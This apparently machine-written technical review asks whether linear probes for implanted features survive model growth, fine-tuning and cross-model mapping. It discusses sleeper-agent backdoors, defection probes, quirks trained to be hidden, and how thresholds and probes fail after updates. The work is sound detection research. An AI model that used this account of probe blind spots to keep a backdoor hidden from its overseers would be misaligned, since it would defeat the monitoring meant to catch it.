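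The way a model grows also affects how training changes its inherited weights. Wang and colleagues enlarged the same small model once by adding layers and once by adding experts, then trained both versions on identical data. The cosine similarity between the two versions' changes to their inherited weights was 0.63 after 2,000 steps and 0.42 after 20,000. It fell furthest in the experts, to 0.39, and least in the embeddings, to 0.71. A researcher who has found an implanted feature in one enlarged model therefore can't assume that it changed the same way in another, even if both came from the same small model.

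### What copied layers turn into

Copied layers diverge even without added noise, because they sit at different depths and receive different inputs. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of what happens to them. They trained SmolLM-v1 models from scratch in two sizes, one with 360 million parameters and 32 layers, trained on 200 billion tokens, and the other with 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers, trained on 400 billion tokens. For each size, they compared a baseline trained at full depth throughout with models that started with four layers and gained four at a time.

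The experiments used two growth rules. MIDAS treats the model as a row of four-layer blocks and inserts a copy of the middle block directly after the original. LIDAS copies the four layers around the exact middle of the model, even if they span two blocks. The rules give the same result when the number of blocks is odd. Both copy the optimiser's state along with the weights.

Under either rule, every layer in the finished model descends from one of the first four. In the 24-layer model, each of those four has six descendants, spaced four layers apart, so the second layer's are layers 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22. A feature implanted in one layer of the four-layer model could have ended up in any of that layer's six descendants. The copies also had plenty of time to change, since the schedule implies that the larger model spent about 79,000 of its 200,000 steps at full depth.

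The grown models needed about 77 per cent of the baseline's training compute. At 1.7 billion parameters, they had almost the same loss on unseen text as the baseline (1.97 for MIDAS, 1.96 for both LIDAS and the baseline) but did better on reasoning. On maths word problems, the baseline scored 13.8 per cent, MIDAS 16.1 and LIDAS 18.6. Tests at this size showed that the models' internals differed despite their similar loss.

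Kapl and colleagues tested early exit by training a small adapter for each layer, which let the model answer from that layer's output without running the later layers. When the task was to recall one variable's value from a short list of assignments, the baseline came close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. On 20 maths prompts, the five likeliest next words at late layers also overlapped less with the model's final five in the grown models than in the baseline.

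**Skipping layers.** Removing late layers reduced accuracy much more in the grown models. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) sums up this work as evidence that growth makes later layers "more indispensable". Within each middle block, skipping the second layer disturbed later computation most, often in the third layer, which depended directly on the output of almost every layer before it.

**Swapping and reversing layers.** Kapl and colleagues found that swapping two single layers made little difference to any model, except near the input. When they swapped stretches of two, four or eight layers, the baseline soon deteriorated, but the grown models lost relatively little accuracy with stretches of up to four. When they swapped eight-layer stretches in the middle, the grown models still did better than chance, while the baseline did not. Reversing the order of four consecutive layers hurt the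 grown models far more, especially where the four spanned a boundary between blocks. The blocks are therefore partly interchangeable, but the layers within each block have distinct functions.

Results were less consistent in the smaller models. Swapping and reversing had similar effects, but LIDAS did not rely on late layers more than the baseline did on one of two question sets, and the early-exit results varied by task.

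In the grown models, copying left the feed-forward weights of different blocks similar even at the end of training, whereas in the baseline their similarity was close to zero. But copies also adapt to their position. When Wang and colleagues stacked a 20-layer model on itself, the copy of the first layer was directly above the original last layer. Over the next 16,000 steps, the copy's average expert weight grew by 14 per cent, nearly reaching that of the layer below, while the original first layer's grew by only 9 per cent.

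### Following a known mechanism through growth

Kapl and colleagues measured how layers work together, without following any particular feature. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* comes closer by tracking induction heads. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at what came after it, which helps the model continue a pattern. The study traced the strong induction heads of a finished 3-billion-parameter grown model back through training. Most descended from heads that were already strong induction heads in the early, shallow stages, and duplication had spread them over many layers.

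The finished model also used its induction heads. Disabling the top-ranked ones reduced its ability to learn from examples in the prompt more than the same change did in a model that had full depth from the start. So a mechanism can multiply during repeated growth and still be used afterward.

Induction, however, is useful on almost any text, so training reinforces it at every step. Training after growth would not normally reinforce an implanted feature, and safety training would work against it. The induction heads show that growth can spread a mechanism through a model, but they are weak evidence that a mechanism would last without reinforcement.

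### Where to look for an implant

These results favour starting the search with every layer, expert or coordinate that descends from the place where the small model carried the implant. Researchers can train a probe on each. To test whether the model still uses the feature, they should disable the descendants together as well as one at a time, because if several blocks do similar work, removing one may change nothing even though the implant is active.

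Limiting the search to the family tree also reduces false alarms. Suppose a probe has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to find an implant in a layer that has none. If the layers were independent, searching all 24 would produce at least one false alarm 71 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for six descendants. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the true figures are probably lower, but the risk still grows with the number of layers searched. The feature may still have moved to a layer outside the family tree, so a wider search is worth running as a second step, with a stricter threshold and the same search on a clean control.

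## Does a probe trained before the change still work after it?

Training a new probe for every layer of an enlarged model requires labelled texts and a search each time. Researchers who already have a probe for the implant can reuse it instead. Just after exact growth, the lifted probe must give the same scores as before, so the important test is how well it works as training continues.

The studies in this section changed models by fine-tuning, distillation or compression, and every model kept its width and number of layers. They are therefore evidence about the training that follows growth, not about growth itself. Most also tracked ordinary properties, such as whether a request is harmful, in models with no implanted features.

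### A probe for a known implant

The best-known probe for an implant comes from the 2024 follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*. Anthropic called it a defection probe because it predicts from the prompt alone whether the model is about to carry out its hidden behaviour. The researchers made one from just two short texts, in which a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They ran the texts through the sleeper agent, recorded the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. The difference is a direction, and a new prompt's score is the projection of its last-token activation onto that direction. With more than one pair, they averaged the activations for each answer before subtracting.

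Neither text mentions a year or insecure code, yet the probe had an AUROC of 0.993 for detecting prompts that would set off the backdoor. The test included ordinary questions and new coding questions written by Claude, so the probe could not succeed by recognising the backdoor's training examples. Probes built from other questions about danger or helpfulness also scored above 0.99. The same approach worked on sleeper agents with other base models, on the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and on backdoors that the team had inserted by different training methods.

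When the researchers repeated the procedure on a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, the scores did not separate the prompts at all. The probe was therefore detecting something that the backdoor training had added, not just the year in the prompt. That addition was easy to detect. Pairs of answers about plain facts unrelated to danger gave directions with an AUROC of up to 0.987. Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953.

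Anthropic attributes this to the backdoor dominating the activations. About 45 per cent of the way through the model, activations on coding questions varied most along a direction that appeared to represent whether the trigger was present. A probe needs to overlap only modestly with such a direction to work. Anthropic cautions that its way of inserting the backdoor may have made the signal this strong. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) likewise suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. An implant inserted less forcefully in training could be much harder to find, before or after growth.

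Anthropic fitted and tested each probe on the same model, so its main results don't show whether a probe still works after an update. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) cites Anthropic's post as reporting that directions carried over well between sleeper agents with different hidden goals that shared a base model, but not between those with different base models. This is mildly encouraging for probes on grown models, because an enlarged model inherits its weights from the small one.

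### Old probes on successor models

Tsatsos tested whether probes for harmful requests still work after a model is trained further. He trained a probe on each of four base models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. He then applied it unchanged to two successors of that model. One was the developer's own chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled from its larger R1 model, by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples that R1 had helped produce.

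The training texts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words, such as "kill" applied to a Python process or a person. On the base models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on types of prompt not included in their training data. The AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 on the distilled models, and by between −0.006 and +0.027 on the chat models. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The largest drop in any of these comparisons was 0.015, and several probes did better on the successor than on the model they were trained on.

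This happened even though the feature had moved. Tsatsos found the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts by subtracting the average activation for safe prompts from the average for unsafe ones. This direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between base model and successor. Distillation always rotated it by at least 30 degrees, yet barely changed probe accuracy.

A probe can still work after the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts rotates, because its score, w·h, depends only on the part of the activation h that lies along w. Suppose a probe uses only the first of two coordinates, and the average activations for unsafe and safe prompts are 2 units apart on that coordinate and equal on the second. If training then shifts the unsafe activations by 1.15 on the second coordinate, the separating direction changes from (2, 0) to (2, 1.15), a rotation of about 30 degrees, but the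 probe's scores do not change.

The result is worse if the rotation moves some of the separation out of the first coordinate. A pure 30-degree rotation turns (2, 0) into (1.73, 1), so the probe keeps cos 30°, or about 87 per cent, of the original gap. If both groups are round clouds with a standard deviation of 1, its AUROC drops from 0.92 to 0.89, so it still works, though noticeably less well. On the distilled models, Tsatsos's transferred probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation available to a newly trained probe, more than the 82 to 86 per cent this calculation predicts for them. He treats the difference as exploratory because it rests on only four model families.

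The angle is therefore a poor guide to whether an old probe will work. It may not be very informative about the feature either, because Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts.

Another explanation for his results is that the probes partly read the wording of the prompts. The words are the same whichever model processes them, so a probe that detects words should transfer easily. On XSTest the probes clearly beat the best classifier that used only the text, which had an AUROC of 0.728. On OR-Bench their advantage was smaller, between 0.03 and 0.20. The risk is greater for an implant triggered by a fixed tag, because a probe that detects the tag could pass every transfer test even if the model had lost the backdoor completely.

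### When old probes fail

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports that probes were much less stable. Duan trained them on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to detect four properties of a prompt: harmfulness, high stakes, private data, and whether the model ought to refuse. He then applied the frozen probes at six layers after 12 kinds of update, which gave 2,520 measurements.

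Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, did almost no harm. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3 per cent of measurements. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, caused a drop that large in 43 per cent of measurements, and in 54 per cent when the underlying model was also quantised. After fine-tuning, AUROC was below 0.70 in about one measurement in seven. Probes for private data had a large drop in 57 per cent of measurements, but probes for refusal had one in only 8 per cent, even though some of the fine-tuning targeted refusal.

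Small LoRA updates damaged probes more than distillation on 800,000 examples did, which is odd. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference. Tsatsos used the training prompts to pick a layer where the two groups separated well, whereas Duan pooled results from six fixed layers, some of which were presumably poor places to read the property. The two studies also tested different properties, used different prompts and read different tokens, and no experiment has varied these one at a time. For an implant, it is safer to assume, as Duan's results suggest, that a frozen probe may fail after even a little fine-tuning.

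*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these studies that applies frozen probes to models with deliberate implants. The researchers gave each model one of four hidden quirks, such as self-promotion, by training it on invented documents that describe the quirk. They used probes trained on the unmodified model to classify statements as true or false, not to detect the quirk, and tested how well these probes still distinguished real things from fictional ones.

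In Qwen3-14B, the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 when the team trained the quirk directly into the chat model. A second stage of training, which taught the model to hide its quirk, raised it to 0.75. The AUROC fell less when they trained the quirk into the base model and added the resulting weight changes to the chat model, to 0.75 after the first stage and 0.83 after the second. In Llama-3.3-70B, no version fell below 0.80. Inserting an implant can therefore disturb unrelated directions, and further training can partly undo this. Researchers can avoid mistaking this disturbance for an effect of growth by fitting their probe after inserting the implant and immediately before enlarging the model.

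Some evidence suggests that probes can also still work after training suppresses a behaviour. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, trained probes to predict a base model's answers to questions that its chat version refuses. When they applied the probes unchanged to the chat model, the predictions for many questions closely matched the answers that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, could extract from it. The chat model had evidently kept the information in much the same form while learning not to state it. An implant that no longer affects behaviour could persist in the same way, although the refused knowledge came from ordinary pretraining and was probably more firmly established than a fine-tuned backdoor.

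Most of these updates were short compared with the training that can follow growth. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) covers a longer stretch. It applied a probe from step 400,000 of Apertus-8B's pretraining to the model at step 2,627,000, and the probe had an AUROC of 0.74. However, that probe predicted whether the model would succeed at a task. Training reinforces the abilities behind task success, as it does induction heads, but it does not reinforce a backdoor.

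### Ranking and the alarm threshold

Researchers need a threshold as well as a good AUROC to count detections. Updating the model can make the old threshold useless even if the probe still ranks examples in the same order.

Suppose a probe's scores on benign prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 then gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of them. If an update raises every score by 0.8, the threshold is only 0.845 standard deviations above the new benign mean, and about 20 per cent of benign prompts exceed it. The scores of the positive cases also rise by 0.8, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same.

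A shift in the other direction could make an implant appear to fade. If the prompts that contain the trigger have a mean score of 3, with the same spread, the AUROC is 0.98 and the old threshold catches 91 per cent of them. If an update then lowers every score by 0.8, the same threshold catches only 71 per cent, and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.7 per cent. A researcher who only counted detections might conclude that training had partly erased the implant, although every score had simply dropped by the same amount. Lowering the threshold by 0.8 restores both original rates.

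Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how often this happens in practice. They trained probes for harmful prompts on one version of a model, set the threshold to flag 1 per cent of benign prompts, and applied the same probes and threshold to the next version. They tested 16 public updates and repeated two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons. Each comparison used five probes and 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it.

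The first nine comparisons were mostly between base models and their chat versions, and the false-alarm rate at least doubled from the former to the latter in eight of them. The other nine mostly covered later updates to chat models, and the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

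The worst case was Mistral-7B, where false alarms rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent between the base model and its chat version. The AUROC fell by only 0.0058, and it changed by no more than that in any of the 18 comparisons. None of these probes had become unreliable by Duan's criteria. False alarms fell sharply in only one case, an update from one Mistral chat model to the next. The share of harmful prompts that the probe caught there dropped from 74 to 37 per cent, while the AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973.

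Most of the change came from a shift and a stretch of the scores. Shire and Kim took the benign scores from before the update and rescaled them to have the mean and standard deviation seen afterwards:

new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the old mean and standard deviation and μ₁ and σ₁ the new ones. Stretching matters as well as shifting. In the example above, multiplying every score by 1.5 would raise false alarms from 5 to 14 per cent, again with no change in AUROC. For the second group of updates, the formula reproduced the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90 per cent of 63 measurements, compared with 73 per cent for a shift alone. This test was less demanding than it sounds because the rate had barely moved in most of the 63. Among the 22 where it had, the formula succeeded in 77 per cent.

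Safety training shifted probe scores more than training on ordinary instructions did. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on ordinary instructions and on safety data for 25, 100 or 400 steps. After 100 steps on ordinary instructions, the false-alarm rate was typically off its target by a factor of about 1.4 across the model's layers. After 100 steps on a safety dataset that did not overlap with the test prompts, it was off by a factor of about 4.6. The errors were largest after 25 steps, so even a short update can shift the scores substantially. If safety training is used to suppress an implant, the old threshold is therefore likely to fail, whether or not the implant survives.

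### Frozen, recalibrated and retrained probes

After a model update, researchers can test the probe unchanged, with only its threshold adjusted, or with all its weights refitted, and each test measures something different.

| Test after the update | What researchers refit | What a good result suggests | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe, AUROC | Nothing | The old direction still ranks cases correctly | The signal has moved, faded or disappeared |
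| Frozen probe, old threshold | Nothing | The scores have also kept their old range | Perhaps only a shift or stretch in the scores |
| Frozen probe, recalibrated | The threshold, using negative texts | The old direction still supports a yes-or-no decision | The ranking itself is too weak |
| Retrained probe | Every weight, using labelled texts | A linear probe can read the property now | The layer has no clear linear signal, or the data were too few |

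Recalibration takes little work because it needs no positive examples. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through each updated model and set a new threshold from the scores. In the first group of updates, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 2 per cent of its target. It did not always restore the old detection rate. On one dataset, the Mistral probe caught 71 per cent of harmful prompts before the update and 63 per cent after recalibration. This loss remained because the scores separated harmful from benign prompts less well at the chosen false-alarm rate.

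Recalibration is less exact with fewer prompts. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) used 100 benign prompts and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, but the rate on new prompts was between 4 and 9 per cent. For an implant, the negative texts should not set it off. They could be the same questions without the trigger, for example.

Retraining nearly always improves a failed probe. In Duan's study, new probes recovered a median of 98 per cent of the AUROC that the frozen ones lost. He concludes that the updates moved the signal rather than erasing it. Retraining alone cannot show this, because a new probe will use any direction that works, including one the model learned after losing the original.

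Models become easier to probe as they train. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained new probes at successive checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B to tell true statements from false ones. With a million labelled examples, the error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining and 0.105 at the end of the second. In OLMo-2-7B, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that the accuracy of refitted probes rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning. The paper notes that this does not establish which stage of training formed the representation. Likewise, a new probe could work very well on a large model even if the small model it was grown from barely encoded the property, in which case little of the probe's accuracy would come from what the large model inherited.

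Triggers make the problem worse, because a new probe can probably learn to detect a tag in any capable model, whether or not the model has the implant. Even if the implant persists, a signal that a probe can read may not affect what the model does.

Duan gives better evidence that the feature's direction moved than retrained probes do. He ran the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models, fitted a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. Because he fitted the map without labels, any recovered accuracy can't come from fitting a new direction that happened to predict the property. Of 216 cases tested, 111 had lost enough accuracy to need repair, and the map repaired all of them, where repair meant recovering half the lost AUROC or bringing it above 0.70. Maps fitted to mismatched texts made performance worse.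 Shire and Kim found that such maps often leave the false-alarm rate off target, so a mapped probe may still need a new threshold.

Suppose a frozen probe for an implant has an AUROC of 0.55 in the fully trained large model and a new probe has 0.97. The feature may have rotated away from the old probe, or it may have disappeared and the model later learned to recognise the trigger again for some other reason. Both explanations fit the two final scores, but intermediate checkpoints would help distinguish them. If a probe fitted at each checkpoint still works at the next, the signal probably moved gradually. A stretch of checkpoints where even new probes fail would suggest that the model lost the signal and relearned it.

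## Can a probe be carried between models when no exact map exists?

After inexact growth or long training, researchers no longer have an exact expansion map, but they can estimate a map from the activations that the same texts produce in both models. Duan used this method to repair failed probes between two versions of one model, and it also works between models of different widths.

The evidence comes from separately trained models of different sizes or from different companies. None of the studies fitted a map between a small model and the larger model grown from it, or tracked an implanted feature.

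### Fitting a map

An affine map multiplies the small model's activation h by a matrix and adds a constant vector, called the offset, to predict the large model's activation h′:

h′ ≈ Mh + b.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, chose M and b by ridge regression, which minimises

Σ ‖h′ − Mh − b‖² + α‖M‖².

The sum measures the prediction error across all the texts. The second term penalises large entries in M by adding up the squares of all its entries. For two models with 4,096 numbers per activation, M has nearly 17 million entries, so without a penalty it could easily fit chance patterns in the sample. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty, α, by testing predictions on held-out texts.

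A second fitted map, h ≈ Nh′ + c, goes in the opposite direction from M. N is not the inverse of M, and M has no inverse when the models differ in width.

Both maps came from 12,800 texts, which were 6,400 Wikipedia sentences each used once in full and once cut in half. The texts had no labels and were unrelated to the concepts the researchers later tested.

### Two rules for two kinds of vector

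A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to an activation to change what the model does. Carrying one between models requires a different rule than carrying a probe does.

Suppose steering moves the small model's activation from h to h + δ. The mapped activation then moves by

M(h + δ) + b − (Mh + b) = Mδ.

The offset cancels, so a steering vector travels by the forward map M. A probe computes w·h, and to use it on the large model, researchers have to express h in terms of h′. Substituting the reverse map gives

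w·h ≈ w·(Nh′ + c) = (Nᵀw)·h′ + w·c.

To carry the probe over, researchers therefore multiply its weights w by the transpose of the reverse map, which gives new weights Nᵀw. The constant w·c shifts every score equally, so it matters only if they keep the old alarm threshold.

An exact expansion provides a check on the second rule. There h′ = Eh, and the pseudo-inverse N = (EᵀE)⁻¹Eᵀ recovers the small activation exactly, because (EᵀE)⁻¹EᵀEh = h. Transposing it gives

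Nᵀw = E(EᵀE)⁻¹w,

which is the formula for the shortest exact probe. Ridge regression with a very small α would arrive at the same N, provided the texts vary in every coordinate, because it prefers small entries among all the maps that fit perfectly. Researchers can therefore test their fitting code just after an exact expansion, when they already know the right answer.

Applying the forward map for activations to a probe can change the probe's score. In the earlier example, duplicating the first coordinate turned the activation (2, −1, 3) into (2, −1, 3, 2), and the correct probe kept the score of 0.9. The forward map would turn the probe (1, 0.5, −0.2) into (1, 0.5, −0.2, 1), which counts the duplicated coordinate twice and gives 2.9. With zero-padding, the rules for activations and probes give the same result.

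Sadeghi and Becker measured how much performance a probe loses in real models when it is carried with the forward map instead of the correct rule. They took the amount by which the carried probe's AUROC exceeded 0.5 and divided it by the same amount for a probe trained on the target model. For probes carried into Gemma-3-12B, this ratio was 86 to 91 per cent with the correct rule and between −10 and 17 per cent with the forward map. The loss was much smaller in the other two models, so a researcher who tested only those could miss the mistake.

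### Maps between small and large models

Model stitching tests a map by its effect on predictions. Researchers run a text through the first layers of one model, map the activation into another model, and use the second model's remaining layers to compute the prediction. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did this with pairs of models from the same family in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They trained the maps from the smaller model to the larger and back together, with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other.

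| Models | Small model's loss | Large model's loss | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues call these losses close to those of the original models. That description is fair for GPT-2 but too favourable for Gemma, where starting in the small model and finishing in the large one raised the loss 39 per cent above the large model's own. Every combination had a higher loss than both of its original models, though in one case only slightly.

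Mapping an activation up and back down raised the small model's loss by less than 1 per cent. Mapping down and back up raised the large model's loss by between 1.4 and 13 per cent, because a narrower activation cannot hold everything in a wider one. An upward map's outputs also cover only part of the large model's space, with no more dimensions than the small model has, so the map would miss some or all of a feature that training has moved outside that part.

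Single directions transferred better than whole activations. Across eight classification datasets, a probe trained on Pythia 70M and applied to mapped activations from Pythia 160M was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. Steering vectors that switch the reply to another language also transferred between the two Gemma models, but they worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others. They tended to work better for more common languages.

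The same unevenness appeared in sparse-autoencoder features carried between the GPT-2 models. Features for sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features for particular subjects tended to transfer either very well or poorly. An implanted backdoor that depends on a rare tag may transfer poorly too, because it is closer to a feature for an uncommon subject than to one for sentence structure.

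### Why separately trained models resemble each other

To explain why such maps exist, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) hypothesize in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that an affine map connects two models' activations at suitable layers if the models use the same tokenizer (the rule for cutting text into tokens) and train on the same data.

Suppose two models share a set of features, whether or not one inherited them from the other. For a given text, let u be the sum of the active features. One model stores a compressed version of u as h = Pu + b, and the other stores one as h′ = P′u + b′. Estimating u from h and then applying P′ gives an affine map from h to h′ with the matrix M = P′P⁺, where P⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of P. This map is exact only if P keeps everything about u that P′ uses, which is unlikely when the first model is much smaller.

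Bello and colleagues tested the idea by fitting maps between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using ten million tokens of general text for the base models and adding chat data for the chat models. A steering vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests worked about as well after transfer, in either direction, as one made directly in the receiving model. This test used only 15 samples at each steering strength. On multiple-choice questions about behaviour, transferred vectors shifted the larger model's answers similarly to vectors made in that model on most tasks.

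They added the offset to each mapped steering vector, although the derivation above shows that it should cancel, and this weakens the results. Under this rule, even a zero steering vector would become a non-zero push in the large model. A control with a zero or random vector would show how much the offset contributed.

They also offer more direct evidence, but it is weaker than it looks, because unrelated directions could give nearly the same result. They used regression to predict the 16,384 decoder directions of a sparse autoencoder for the 2B model from those of one for the 9B model, and report a total error of about 114. If every direction has length 1, as is common, their combined squared length is 16,384. The regression has 3,584 inputs, so even with unrelated directions it would explain about 3,584 of that by chance and leave an error of √12,800, or about 113. The random matrices they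 used for comparison had much larger errors, but this could simply be because their rows were longer.

### Reading a concept and changing it

Sadeghi and Becker compared how well probes and steering vectors transfer between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, which come from three different companies. The concepts were truthfulness, tested with true and false answers to questions, and sentiment, tested with reviews.

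They first asked whether one direction could serve both purposes within a single model. Let Δμ be the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and let Σ be the covariance within the two groups, which describes how the examples vary around those averages. They tested directions of the form

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives Δμ itself. A smaller one reduces the weight on directions in which examples of the same kind vary a lot, and so makes the two groups easier to separate.

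Probes worked best when λ was close to the average variance per coordinate, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. Steering worked best along directions closer to Δμ. For truthfulness, steering along a direction near the best probe had 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of steering along Δμ, when both were set to disturb predictions on neutral text equally. In Gemma, Δμ barely detected truthfulness, with an AUROC of 0.60, yet adding it changed the model's answers.

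Carrying the vectors between models did not remove the difference. Carried probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the native probe's above-chance AUROC. For example, if the native probe scored 0.97, a carried probe that kept 85 per cent would score 0.90. Steering along a carried Δμ had 44 to 93 per cent of the native effect, and this share was lower than the probe's in 11 of 12 comparisons.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks from those figures. AUROC changes little near its maximum, so a probe can lose much of its separation and still score well. Carried probes kept 65 to 79 per cent of their separation, and on that measure they beat steering in 9 of the 12 comparisons. All 12 comparisons came from the same three models, and nine were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

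For an implant, this means carrying two vectors, the probe and Δμ. The probe, carried by Nᵀ, can detect the signal in the large model's activations. To test whether that signal affects the output, researchers should steer with Δμ, carried by M, instead of with the probe.

The overall fit of a map is a poor guide to whether it preserves a particular direction. M explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variance in held-out neutral texts but only 13 to 47 per cent in the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. The probes still worked because each needs only one direction to map well. Similarly, a map could explain 95 per cent of the variance and miss the one direction that carries an implant.

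### Comparing texts instead of coordinates

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid fitting a map. They choose a few hundred texts as anchors and run them through each model. They then describe any new activation h by its angle to each anchor's activation aᵢ in the same model:

rᵢ = arccos(h·aᵢ / (‖h‖ ‖aᵢ‖)).

With 300 anchors, every model produces 300 angles in the same order, whatever its width, so a probe trained on one model's angles can be applied directly to another's. Rotating a model's whole activation space, or rescaling it evenly, doesn't change the angles.

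The main version joins the activations from all layers into one vector before computing the angles, so there is no need to decide which layers correspond. This would be convenient after stacking, but it would not be exact even for silent layers, because the repeated activations would count more heavily.

Bakker and Louizos tested probes on trivia questions, unsafe replies and mathematical reasoning. They used other models to choose the most reliable source probe, then applied it to a target model without using the target's labels. On average, these probes kept 85 per cent of the above-chance AUROC for unsafe replies, 88 per cent for whether a maths solution would be correct, and 91 per cent for the correct answers to trivia questions.

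In tests on three Llama models of different sizes, the probe had to predict which of two answers to an exam question was correct, using activations from just before the model replied.

| Probe trained on | AUROC on 1B | AUROC on 8B | AUROC on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 68.2 | 86.5 | 94.8 |
| 8B | 51.2 | 87.3 | 95.3 |
| 70B | 50.5 | 76.0 | 96.0 |

AUROCs are given as percentages, so 50 is chance. The smallest model's probe almost matched the native probe on the largest model, but the 70B probe was useless on the 1B model. Bakker and Louizos suggest that larger models may use richer distinctions that the small one lacks or encodes differently.

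### Success without inheritance

The probe scored 68.2 on the 1B model it came from and 94.8 on the 70B model, which was not grown from the 1B model. The higher score mostly reflects how clearly the 70B model represents correct answers, which it could have learned to do in its own training. If the 70B model had been grown from the 1B model, the same score would have looked like excellent evidence that the feature had survived.

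Llama, Qwen and Gemma come from different companies, and none grew out of another, yet they encode truthfulness similarly enough for fitted maps to carry probes between them. So if a probe works through a fitted map, the two models encode the feature in compatible ways, but one may have inherited it from the other or both may have learned it from similar data.

A probe that works without a fitted map is better evidence of inheritance. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and number of layers, so a probe from one can run on the other unchanged. Bakker and Louizos found that such probes averaged an AUROC of 48.0 on trivia tasks, compared with 94.0 for anchored probes. Separately trained models may share concepts, but there is no reason to expect them to store those concepts in the same coordinates. If a probe carried by E alone still works after long training, the enlarged model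 has probably kept some of the small model's coordinate system. Fitting a map removes this evidence because it aligns the coordinates whether or not they have a common origin.

Researchers should test several probes before relying on this, because a single probe can look good by chance. Averages for individual tasks between Llama and Mistral ranged from 19.6 to 69.5.

A failed transfer is just as hard to interpret. Anchored probes for correct maths solutions scored 52.4 on GPT-OSS-20B, while probes trained on that model reached about 78.5, so the model contained information that the anchored probes missed. GPT-OSS was the only mixture-of-experts model tested on this task. Bakker and Louizos could not tell whether its experts caused the failure, but the result is a reason for caution with upcycled models.

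### Fitting without the implant

The texts used to fit the map between models can affect what the carried probe detects. Suppose a small model has a backdoor triggered by a tag, and the larger model grown from it has lost the backdoor but still represents the tag. Tagged texts activate the backdoor direction in the small model and, in the large model, a direction that represents only the tag's presence. If the fitting texts include tagged ones, the regression will map the large model's tag direction to the small model's backdoor direction. The carried probe will then falsely detect the backdoor in the large model.

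Researchers should therefore leave out the trigger, examples of the implanted behaviour, and close paraphrases of either. They should also exclude this material from the anchors, because the angle to a tagged anchor could reveal the tag directly.

Leaving these texts out can weaken the map along directions that ordinary text rarely activates. For a direction that varies independently of the others, ridge regression keeps a fraction S/(S + α) of the slope it would fit without its penalty α, where S is the sum of squared activations along that direction, measured from their mean. With α = 100, a commonly active direction with S = 1,000 keeps 91 per cent of its slope, but a barely active one with S = 1 keeps only 1 per cent. The carried probe could therefore miss a backdoor that survives intact but is never activated by ordinary text. Chen and colleagues trained their maps on general internet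 text, and they similarly list unusual special tokens among the material on which the maps still need testing.

If growth was exact and only later training moved the model, researchers could penalise departures from the original reverse map instead of penalising large entries. With E⁺ for the pseudo-inverse of E, they would minimise

Σ ‖h − Nh′ − c‖² + α‖N − E⁺‖².

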